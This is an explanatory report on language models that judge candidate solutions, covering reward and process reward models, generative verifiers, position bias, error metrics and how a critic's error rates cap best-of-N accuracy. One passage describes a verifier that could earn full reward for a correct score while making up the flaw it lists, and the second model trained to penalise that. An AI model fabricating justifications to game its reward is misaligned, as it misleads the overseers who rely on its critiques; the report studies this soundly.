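# Language models as critics of candidate solutions: how reliably they judge correctness

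## What is a critic model, and what is it asked to do?

A critic model is a language model that evaluates attempts at a task, usually those of another language model. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a hard math problem, which differ because language models choose their words partly at random. Only one solution is right. A second model, the critic, must read all eight and find the right one without an answer key. A random pick would succeed one time in eight, and a vote among the final answers would not help, since the right answer appears only once.

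The model that writes the solutions is the generator. Each attempt, finished or partial, is a candidate. The critic reads candidates and returns a score, a verdict, a written critique or some mix of these. The judge is the model or person whose verdict decides. In the case above the critic is also the judge, but a person could just as well read the critic's comments and make the choice. (Reinforcement learning has an older and different use of the word: in the training methods that Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, review, a "critic" predicts how much reward to expect. Papers on the present subject often say "verifier" instead.)

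Ground truth is an independent standard of correctness, such as a known answer, an expert's grade or a formal proof check. The critic does not see it, but researchers need it to measure how often the critic is right. Most experiments therefore use problems with known answers. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used about 4,400 such problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Its critics judged eight solutions per problem from each generator, four right and four wrong where the samples allowed. This mix is easier to judge than a set with only one correct solution in eight.

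### Where critics came from

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the basic method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each of 7,500 grade-school problems, labelled every solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems that model ranked 100 candidates and the system returned the top one, which helped about as much as making the generator thirty times larger. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a critic on 800,000 human labels of individual steps, and it picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of a set of competition problems. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, prompted GPT-4 and other chat models, without special training, to compare two answers, to grade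 one, or to grade one against a reference solution. Many later critics, called generative verifiers, combine these ideas. They are general-purpose models that write out their checking in words and then give a verdict.

The labels in these experiments follow different standards. Cobbe and colleagues counted a solution as correct if it reached the right number, knowing that its reasoning could be bad. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a far stricter standard for 200 solutions, most of them proofs, to olympiad-level problems. Mathematically trained annotators marked every step, taking an average of 90 minutes per solution before review, and counted any step that built on an earlier mistake as wrong. The same critic could score well against the 2021 labels and poorly against these. Some questions also leave out information needed to determine the right answer. *Limits of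 Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic critic can be perfectly accurate on a set of tasks that includes such questions.

### Four jobs

A critic's simplest task is to accept or reject each candidate on its own. It may accept three of eight candidates, or none, so the designer needs a rule for both outcomes. Zhou and colleagues score the result as a random draw from the accepted candidates, or from the full set if the critic rejects them all.

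A critic asked to rank candidates only has to put better ones above worse ones, either by scoring each or by comparing them in pairs. It can do this well even if its scores mean nothing in absolute terms. But a ranking always puts some candidate first, even when all of them are wrong.

A critic can also be asked to locate the first error in a solution. Lightman and colleagues remarked that when no final answer is easy to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. In practice, a model can reject a flawed solution without finding that mistake. When Pandit and colleagues used GPT-5 as a critic, it rejected 94% of the flawed solutions. When a separate prompt asked for the first faulty step, it named the right one in only 63% of those solutions, and in the rest it named a wrong step or none.

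Finally, a critic can write a critique, an explanation of what is wrong and why. In *Hard2Verify*, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general identity but proved it for only one input, and an annotator noted that the equality holds only at that point. A critique like this is useful to someone who could not have found the flaw alone, so critiques matter for scalable oversight, the supervision of AI work that the supervisor cannot fully check. Critiques are also the hardest output to grade, because a critic can correctly reject a proof but give the wrong reason.

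### Correct, or merely preferred

Much of the early confidence in model judges came from their agreement with human preferences. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices matched those preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. In the same paper, GPT-4 judged pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders, and passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Prompting it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3. In one elementary example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers it was judging misled it. Twenty trials with a 2023 model are weak evidence of how often judges make such errors, but they show that a judge can agree with people about chat answers and still be bad at marking arithmetic.

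Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argued in *JudgeBench* that human raters are part of the problem. As questions get harder, crowd workers short of time tend to favour the answer that sounds more plausible or is longer, so agreement with them stops being evidence of correctness. Tan and colleagues therefore built 350 pairs of GPT-4o answers, each with one objectively right answer and one wrong one. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing when it judged these pairs. The test is deliberately hard because it keeps only questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, but these are also the only questions on which choosing among candidates can make a difference.

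### Counting a critic's mistakes

A critic that accepts or rejects candidates can make two kinds of error, rejecting a correct candidate or accepting a wrong one, so describing its errors takes more than one number. The true-acceptance rate (TPR, from "true positive rate") is the share of correct candidates that the critic accepts. The false-acceptance rate (FPR) is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The true-rejection rate (TNR) is the share of wrong candidates that it rejects, which equals one minus the FPR. The table applies these rates to two critics, one of which judges without reading the candidates, on 100 invented candidates, 75 correct and 25 wrong.

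| | Critic that reads | Critic that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates accepted (of 75) | 60 | 75 |
| Wrong candidates accepted (of 25) | 10 | 25 |
| TPR | 80% | 100% |
| FPR | 40% | 100% |
| TNR | 60% | 0% |
| Plain accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Balanced F1 | 69% | 0% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, cannot tell the two critics apart. Accepting everything earns whatever share of the candidates happens to be correct. Balanced F1 removes this free credit by taking the harmonic mean of the two rates:

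$$\text{Balanced F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TPR} \cdot \text{TNR}}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, so a critic scores well only if it does well on both correct and wrong candidates. The ordinary F1 score uses precision (the share of accepted candidates that are correct) where balanced F1 uses TNR. On the table's numbers, ordinary F1 would put the critic that reads nothing ahead, by 86% to 83%.

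Real critics behave like the right-hand column more often than one might expect. In *Hard2Verify*, experts marked 58% of 1,860 steps as correct. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the faulty ones. Its balanced F1 was only 25%, although its plain accuracy works out at about 63%. Plain accuracy also depends on the mix of correct and faulty candidates. A solution counts as correct only if every step is, and the published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions passed. A critic that accepted everything would therefore be 58% accurate on steps but 21% on whole solutions.

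*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) defines a harsher correction, which subtracts from plain accuracy the accuracy a critic would get by always giving the likelier verdict. Both critics in the table then score zero. That is fair for someone who wants a verdict on a single answer, but it understates the value of the critic that reads, since 86% of the candidates it accepts are correct, against 75% of the whole batch. Balanced F1 also has a limitation, because it gives both kinds of mistake equal weight whatever the use. Given the eight solutions from the opening case, the critic that reads would on average accept nearly three of the seven wrong ones, and these would usually outnumber the single right one.

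Coverage, unlike these rates, is a property of the generator. It is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives coverage as $1-(1-p)^N$ when each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p. A generator that succeeds one time in eight has a coverage of 66% with eight attempts and 99% with thirty-two, but a random pick from those attempts is still correct only 12.5% of the time. With eight attempts, a critic can raise accuracy from 12.5% to at most 66% by selection alone.

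Papers differ in which class they call "positive". *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) uses TPR and TNR as defined here. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which also tests on the *Hard2Verify* solutions, counts "contains an error" as the positive class. Its recall is the share of flawed proofs that the system catches, which is the TNR. Its precision is the share of flagged proofs that are flawed, and converting that into a TPR requires knowing what share of all the proofs are flawed. The rest of this report uses "positive" to mean a correct candidate and converts figures from papers with the opposite convention. Balanced F1 needs no conversion, since swapping the classes only swaps TPR and TNR.

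### Is checking easier than solving?

Using a critic rests on the hope that judging a solution is easier than producing one. Cobbe and colleagues gave this as a reason for training verifiers, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls it the working premise of best-of-N, which means generating N candidates and submitting the one the critic prefers.

Checking a solution is sometimes much easier than producing one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to fill in and moments to check. It also lists tasks where checking takes about as long as solving, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, and tasks where checking can take longer, such as fact-checking an essay rather than writing it. An answer key or a thorough set of tests makes checking easy for almost any task, but people mostly use critics when they have neither, so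 examples like sudoku are not much of a guide.

P ≠ NP is the conjecture that, roughly, some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. It supports the idea that checking is easier than solving only for problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check by definition. It does not settle whether a ten-page argument in English can be checked quickly. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) draws the practical consequence that when the check is an approximate judgment of quality, using it to select outputs raises their expected quality but guarantees nothing.

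Experiments give mixed evidence on whether language models are better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, on invented facts. The models generally learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. After further training on a changed answer, they produced the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old. A critic in that state would accept two candidates that contradict each other. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* also cites a contrary result, in which models were better at writing test oracles (the part of a software test that states the expected result) than at telling which oracles were correct.

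Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each mark its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the share of steps that a model marked correctly exceeded the share that it had solved correctly. This is weaker evidence than it appears that models judge better than they solve, because a critic that approves every step agrees with the experts on exactly the steps that the generator got right. Its marking accuracy therefore equals the solving rate, and catching even a few errors would raise it above that rate.

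In the same experiments by Pandit and colleagues, models that were better at solving hard problems were generally also better at catching errors. Tan and colleagues had built *JudgeBench* on the intuition that a model which cannot reliably produce the right answer will also struggle to recognise it. If so, critics will tend to be weakest on the problems where they are most needed. How closely the two skills are related has to be measured separately for each kind of task and each generation of models.

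## How does a critic turn its reading into a score?

A language model outputs a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and a critic's designer has to turn these probabilities into a score. The main designs differ in what the critic reads, what its score means, and how often two candidates get the same score.

### One score for the whole solution

A trained scalar reward model reads a problem and one candidate and returns a single number. One way to build it, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used for their critics, is to take a pretrained model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small one that outputs a number z. A sigmoid function then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

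$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training pushes r towards 1 on solutions labelled correct and towards 0 on solutions labelled wrong, so r becomes an estimate of the probability that a solution is correct.

Cobbe and colleagues trained their 2021 verifier to make this prediction after every token of the solution, not only at the end. This was harder to learn, but the resulting critic eventually did better, perhaps because it could not simply memorise final answers. They also found that a small verifier still helped a much larger generator, and suspected that the verifier was often relying on rough cues instead of checking the work. A scalar model can do little checking because it has to produce its number without writing down intermediate working.

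### A score for every step

A process reward model reads the problem and a solution up to some step, and returns a score for that step. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on steps that people had marked positive, negative or neutral, and they used the labels only up to the first mistake. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. Ten steps scored 0.98 each give a product of 0.82, and thirty give 0.55, so this method tends to favour short solutions. Other systems use the average or the lowest step score.

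Human labels are expensive. The common substitute, Monte Carlo estimation, needs only the final answer to each training problem. A model continues the solution from step t several times, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer:

$$\hat{q}_t = \frac{K_t}{N}$$

Here N is the number of continuations and K<sub>t</sub> the number that succeed. Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations per step. They tried the fraction K<sub>t</sub>/N as a "soft" label, and a "hard" label that counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. With only eight continuations, the fraction has a standard error of about 18 percentage points if the true chance of success is one half. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that a critic trained to match the fraction exactly may learn the noise.

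The larger problem is that the fraction estimates whether a particular model can still reach the right answer from this point, not whether the step is valid. More samples would not fix this. As Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, a wrong step can get a high label because the model later corrects it, and a valid step can get a low label because the model makes errors afterwards. They compared hard labels from seven Qwen2.5 models with human labels, and the two agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. A general model with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse than a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71% when they used a second model to find continuations that had succeeded by correcting the step, and counted those as failures.

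Most process reward models learn from labels of this kind, but a model with that name may score either the chance of eventual success or the correctness of the step itself. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes in a footnote that some papers use the first meaning, while it uses the second.

The choice of training labels affects what the critic is good at. Zhang and colleagues trained critics with 7 billion parameters on different labels and tested them on ProcessBench, where a critic must identify the first wrong step in a solution or state that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the critic's accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. The critic trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo samples scored 40.1, while the one trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5. But when the same critics picked one of eight solutions and only the final answer counted, the Monte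 Carlo critic did slightly better, at 65.9% against 64.9% (a plain majority vote got 66.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to grading by final answer, which rewards a critic for tolerating bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

The right meaning therefore depends on the task. The chance of eventual success may well be the better score for choosing which unfinished solution to continue. A proof has no final answer to reach, so validity matters instead, and the Monte Carlo method has no correct answers to count. *LeanPRM* (2026) therefore gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. It pairs each step of an English proof with a line of Lean code and counts the step as wrong if Lean rejects the line. These labels don't depend on what a model does next, but they can mark a correct step as wrong. In one example, Lean rejects the line for a correct step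 only because the line names a library lemma in a form that the installed version does not accept.

### Writing out the check first

A generative verifier can write out its reasoning before it scores a solution, which a scalar model cannot do. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a model to read a problem and a solution, write a step-by-step check, and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token, averaged over 32 separately written checks. Another model wrote the training checks using a reference solution, which the critic was never given, and the researchers kept only the checks that reached the right verdict.

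One test problem prices two streaming services at $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The candidate solution ignored the word "each" and gave $8 as the total. A scalar model scored this wrong solution at 0.999, while the generative verifier calculated the price as $16 and scored the solution at 0.0015. For a solution to a harder problem that contained an algebra mistake, the scalar model gave 0.827 and the generative verifier 0.438, so the verifier still assigned substantial probability to "Yes". On the full grade-school test, using a Gemma 2 critic with 9 billion parameters to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4%.

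*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a generative verifier for proofs by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of showing it examples to copy. Experts scored proofs 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and predicts a score s′, and its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score. Because this reward depends only on the score, the verifier can get full reward for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it made up the flaw it lists.

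To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues trained a second model to rate whether the problems a critique lists exist and justify its score, and multiplied the critic's reward by this rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores did not become less accurate. But the critic had been trained to earn high ratings from this same model, so the increase is weaker evidence that the critiques are honest than new ratings from experts would be.

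### Asking for a number

The simplest design needs no training. A prompt gives a general-purpose model the problem, one candidate solution and an instruction to rate it, say from 1 to 20, and a program extracts the number from the reply.

A critic's numerical scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct rate its own programs from 1 to 10. On one problem it gave a score of 10 to 12 of the 16 programs, although only four were correct, and the program selected was too slow for large inputs. On another, it gave the only correct program an 8 and a wrong one a 10. They attribute this to the critic grading candidates one at a time, which leaves it without a common scale for comparing them.

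Using only the printed number also discards information. A model that prints "16" has given some probability to 15, 17 and the other possible scores, and a program with access to those probabilities can use them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) did this with a two-point scale, using the probability of the word "Correct" relative to "Incorrect" as the score.

### Comparing two candidates

A pairwise critic reads the problem and two candidates together. It returns either a preference or a rating for each candidate that takes the other into account. To choose among many candidates, the system has to compare them in a tournament.

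*Mind the Gap* used a knock-out tournament. This takes only 15 comparisons for 16 candidates, but one wrong judgment can eliminate the only correct candidate. Singh and colleagues adapted the Swiss system from chess, which eliminates no one and pairs candidates with similar records in each round. A candidate's final score is its share of wins, with each win weighted by the gap between the two candidates' ratings, so a 9 against a 3 counts more than a 6 against a 5.

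With GPT-OSS-20B as both generator and critic, comparing candidates in a tournament raised accuracy on the CodeContests programming benchmark to 73.3%, from 66.1% when the critic rated each program alone. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes per bug and then judged them without running any code. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the bugs, choosing by separate ratings solved 28.3%, and choosing by comparisons solved 33.3%. The tournaments used up to three critic calls per candidate, while separate rating used one. The extra calls do not seem to explain the difference, since when each method had 64 model calls in total, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45% on coding problems with comparisons and 33% with separate ratings.

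Comparing two candidates in one prompt introduces position bias, a judge's tendency to favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt rather than its quality. The usual test is to swap the two candidates and ask again. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) ran this test with four judges on pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from *JudgeBench*. When a judge preferred the same answer in both orders, its original verdict was right 60% to 69% of the time, but when its preference changed with the order, the original verdict was right only 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

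A fixed correction will not remove the bias, because its size and even its direction vary:

- In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions.
- In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of articles, the same model favoured the one shown second in 273 of 329 order-dependent cases.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned much more heavily towards second place in those tests, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no lean.

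The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that the bias is largest when the candidates are close in quality, which is also when selection depends most on the critic. Judging every pair in both orders balances out the bias but requires twice as many judgments.

### Working through a list of criteria

A critic can also answer several narrow questions in place of one broad one. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026), a critic for generated images, first splits the user's request into K yes-or-no questions. It then reads the image and answers each one, and the score is the share of questions answered "yes":

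$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(q_k, y)$$

where J is 1 if image y satisfies question q<sub>k</sub> and 0 otherwise. If the request is for two red cubes on a glass table, the questions might cover the number of cubes, their colour and the table, and an image with three red cubes on a glass table would score 0.67.

A score like this gives credit for partial success, which suits images better than proofs or programs. A program that meets nine of ten requirements but prints the wrong result would score 0.9. Using a list also doesn't eliminate position bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order of the entries in a rubric (a written scoring guide) changed the top-ranked candidate on 15% to 41% of prompts.

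### LLM-as-a-Verifier

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, July 2026) combines several of these ideas. It uses a general-purpose model, in most tests Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no extra training. The candidates are mostly trajectories, which are records of everything an AI agent did on a task, including its commands and their output. Each prompt contains the task, one criterion and two trajectories, labelled A and B. The model writes an analysis and then scores each trajectory from 1 (incorrect) to 20 (correct). It writes the scores as letters instead of digits so that a program can look up the probability of every possible score.

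For one criterion c and one run k, the critic's score for a trajectory is

$$s_{c,k} = \sum_{g=1}^{G} \phi_g\,p_g$$

where

- G is the number of score tokens;
- p<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the model gives to the g-th score token in that run;
- φ<sub>g</sub> is the number that this token stands for.

This is an expected value, which averages all the possible scores by their probabilities. The trajectory's final score R is the average over all C criteria and K repeated runs:

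$$R = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{c=1}^{C} s_{c,k}$$

Suppose the critic gives one candidate a score of 16 with probability 0.6 and 18 with probability 0.4, and gives another candidate 16 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. An ordinary judge reports the likeliest score, 16, for both. The expected scores are far apart:

$$0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 18 = 16.8 \qquad\qquad 0.6 \times 16 + 0.4 \times 10 = 13.6$$

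Ties like this are common. On Terminal-Bench V2, which has 89 long tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, an ordinary judge gave both trajectories the same score in 27% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues examined one pair in which both agents had sped up a database query but only one had properly checked that the output was unchanged. Over 100 runs, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct trajectory 12 times and tied 88 times. Expected scores on the same scale preferred the correct one 69 times and the wrong one 31 times, and with 20 points the split was 77 to 23. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have given about 56 correct choices, so the probabilities added useful information, but less than the rise from 12 to 69 might suggest.

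Over a larger sample of pairs with one success and one failure, the critic scored the successful trajectory higher 73.1% of the time with one score token and 77.5% with twenty. Kwok and colleagues attribute the improvement to a cleaner signal, measured as the average gap between the scores of correct and incorrect trajectories divided by the spread of that gap. This ratio rose only from 0.775 to 0.799. If the gaps follow a bell curve, that increase would raise accuracy by less than one percentage point, so much of the gain probably comes from breaking ties.

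The three criteria are whether the trajectory meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%. Repeated runs also helped.

The method needs access to token probabilities, which the providers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 do not offer. Instead, GPT-5.5 can write the analysis, and Gemini 2.5 Flash can read it and supply the probabilities. With a single run, this combination was right on 80.1% of pairs, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores.

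### Twenty candidates without 190 comparisons

To pick a winner, Kwok and colleagues rescale R to run from 0 to 1 and convert each pair of scores into a preference:

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$$

The candidates' scores of 16.8 and 13.6 rescale to 0.83 and 0.66, so the first candidate gets 0.54 of a win and the second gets 0.46. Because the rescaled scores can differ by at most 1, a candidate can get at most 0.73 of a win from one comparison.

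Comparing every pair among 20 candidates would take 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 comparisons. The tournament gets by with fewer in three stages:

1. **Ring pass.** The program arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each with its neighbour. This takes 20 comparisons, and every candidate appears once in slot A and once in slot B.
2. **Choice of pivots.** The candidates with the best average results, here three, become the pivots.
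3. **Pivot rounds.** Each of the other 17 candidates meets each pivot, which takes 51 comparisons, and the pivots meet one another, which takes 3.

The total is 20 + 51 + 3 = 74 comparisons, or slightly fewer because the program skips pairs already compared in the ring. The candidate with the highest average preference wins. Averaging matters because pivots are compared many more times than the other candidates.

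The ring counters position bias by placing each candidate once in slot A and once in slot B. If the critic adds a small bonus to whichever candidate is in slot A, each candidate benefits once and suffers once, so the two effects cancel. They cancel fully only if the bonus is the same for every pair, which is doubtful if the bias grows when candidates are close. Kwok and colleagues claim only that it cancels on average. The pivot rounds lack this balance because the published pseudocode always puts the challenger first and the pivot second.

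In a test with 20 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, a random attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Selecting an attempt using three pivots raised this to 66.2% with 4,723 comparisons in total, and comparing every pair raised it to 67.4% with 13,111. The Swiss-style tournament from *V1* reached 65.9% at best, with 7,000 comparisons. Most of the gain took relatively few comparisons, since the Swiss tournament had already reached 64.6% after 1,400.

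### Results on the benchmarks

For the main Terminal-Bench result, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each of 89 tasks. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time on average, and the attempts that the critic chose succeeded 86.5% of the time, a gain of about three tasks. The best competing system that Kwok and colleagues list scored 84.7%.

They also report that an ideal selector, one that always finds a successful attempt if there is one, would reach 98.9% on this benchmark if it could choose from attempts by all the systems on the public leaderboard. The critic, which reached 86.5%, chose only among five attempts by GPT-5.5, on which an ideal selector would reach 92.1%. The critic therefore gained 3.4 of the 9 points that selection could have added. Going from 92.1% to 98.9% would require other candidates to choose from.

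On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the critic chose among one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models averaged 76.1%, the critic's choices reached 78.2%, and an ideal selector would have reached 84.4%. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 76.8%, only 1.4 points below the critic's choices. On MedAgentBench, where agents work with simulated patient records, choosing among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73.3%.

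The scoring method made the biggest difference on robot videos. In pairs from RoboRewardBench, a critic has to decide which of two robots got further with its task. Qwen 3.6 35B was right 70.8% of the time as an ordinary judge. With expected scores, its accuracy was 81.5% from a single run, about the same as the best model trained specially to judge robots, and 87.4% when the scores were averaged over eight runs.

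## How much can an imperfect critic improve the final answer?

Generating more candidates raises coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, but the critic must still choose which answer the user receives. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, wrote 10,000 solutions to each of 128 competition problems, coverage was 98%, but majority voting chose the correct answer on only about 43% of the problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for how much of such a gap a critic with known error rates can close.

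### The success formula

Suppose a generator writes N candidates for one problem, the critic accepts or rejects each, and the system submits one of the accepted candidates at random. Each candidate is correct with probability p. The probability that a candidate is correct and the critic accepts it is

$$a = \text{TPR} \times p$$

and the probability that the critic accepts it, right or wrong, is

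$$s = a + \text{FPR} \times (1-p)$$

The critic rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>. The system then submits nothing, which counts as a failure. Otherwise it submits an accepted candidate, and an accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. Multiplying the two gives

$$\text{success} = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

N appears only in the second factor, which approaches 1 as candidates are added. Success therefore levels off at a/s, the precision ceiling.

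If a generator is right 20% of the time and a critic has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, then a = 0.18, s = 0.42 and the ceiling is 0.43. The table covers this critic and two improved versions.

| Candidates | Coverage | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3 | TPR 0.9, FPR 0.1 | TPR 1, FPR 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
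| 8 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

With four candidates, the system achieves most of the improvement possible with the original critic. With sixteen, a correct candidate is almost always present, but the system still submits a wrong one more than half the time. Cutting the critic's false positive rate (FPR) to 0.1 raises the maximum accuracy to 0.69, while ensuring that it never rejects a correct candidate adds only two points.

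Writing the ceiling as odds shows why. Before the critic reads a candidate, the odds that it is correct are 1 to 4. Acceptance multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{\text{ceiling}}{1-\text{ceiling}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

The original critic's ratio of TPR to FPR is 3, which raises the odds of a correct answer from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4. Lowering its FPR to 0.1 would triple the ratio, while raising its TPR from 0.9 would increase the ratio by at most 11%. A critic that rejects more than half the correct candidates can still be useful if its FPR is low enough. With a TPR of 0.45 and an FPR of 0.05, the ceiling is again 0.69, although accuracy with sixteen candidates is only 0.62 because the critic more often rejects them all.

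*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses one component to propose errors in a solution and another to confirm or overturn each of them. This design is meant to raise the true-rejection rate while limiting how many correct solutions are wrongly rejected. Using more computation to propose errors raised the true-rejection rate at first, but the rate then levelled off.

Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, reaches the same formula for a system that writes candidates one at a time and submits the first one the critic accepts. The two systems are equally accurate because the first accepted candidate is as likely to be correct as a random accepted one. But the system that stops early writes far fewer candidates, an average of 2.4 in the example with a limit of sixteen.

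### Easy problems and hard ones

The formula holds for one problem at a time and assumes that the candidates for that problem are independent. Near-duplicate candidates break this assumption, and Iyengar warns that they may bias the predictions when N is large.

An average solve rate can also overstate how much repeated attempts help. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the 128 competition problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The measured figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

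The ceiling also falls when solve rates vary between problems. Suppose half the problems have a solve rate of 0.39 and half have 0.01. The average solve rate is still 0.2, but the original critic's ceiling is 0.66 on the easier half and 0.03 on the harder half, which averages to 0.34 instead of 0.43. Nearly all the solutions the critic accepts on the harder half are wrong because it has so few correct ones to choose from.

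Adding a second generator helps only if it solves problems that the first one fails. Iyengar found that Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same competition problems as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Mixing the two raised coverage by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures were independent. Software agents' failures also overlap. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that 26 of the 500 issues were solved by none of them, so no critic could have picked a working fix for those issues from their attempts.

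### An unlimited budget does not rescue a weak generator

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) stated the limit earlier, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, for programs checked by unit tests. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used much larger test suites to determine whether those programs were correct. People wrote the original tests, so no critic model was involved, but a test suite that accepts some wrong programs also has a precision ceiling.

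For several weak models, that ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so they could not have caught up however many attempts they made. Whether a cheap model with enough retries can replace an expensive one therefore depends on the checker. With a perfect checker it can, at least on problems that the cheap model sometimes solves.

Two papers on the same kind of data seem to disagree about which generators produce the most false positives because they use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues report more "false positives" from weaker models, measured as the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Iyengar reports the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong programs that are accepted, and finds that it rises with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval.

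Both can be true because the strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though those it makes are harder to catch. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and the tests pass every correct program. With the two FPRs just given, 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

A critic's FPR therefore has to be measured again whenever the generator changes. If the critic gives scores, adjusting the threshold for each generator can fix part of the problem. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed the larger model's wrong answers more often. When each generator had its own threshold, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 did. The larger model's right and wrong answers had both been scoring higher than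 the smaller model's.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

The formula treats a wrong answer and no answer as equal failures. For a program that will handle payments, they are not equal. Emadi gives a correct answer a value v, a wrong one a loss ℓ, and each attempt a cost c. Another attempt is worth making only if

$$v\,p\,\text{TPR} > \ell\,(1-p)\,\text{FPR} + c$$

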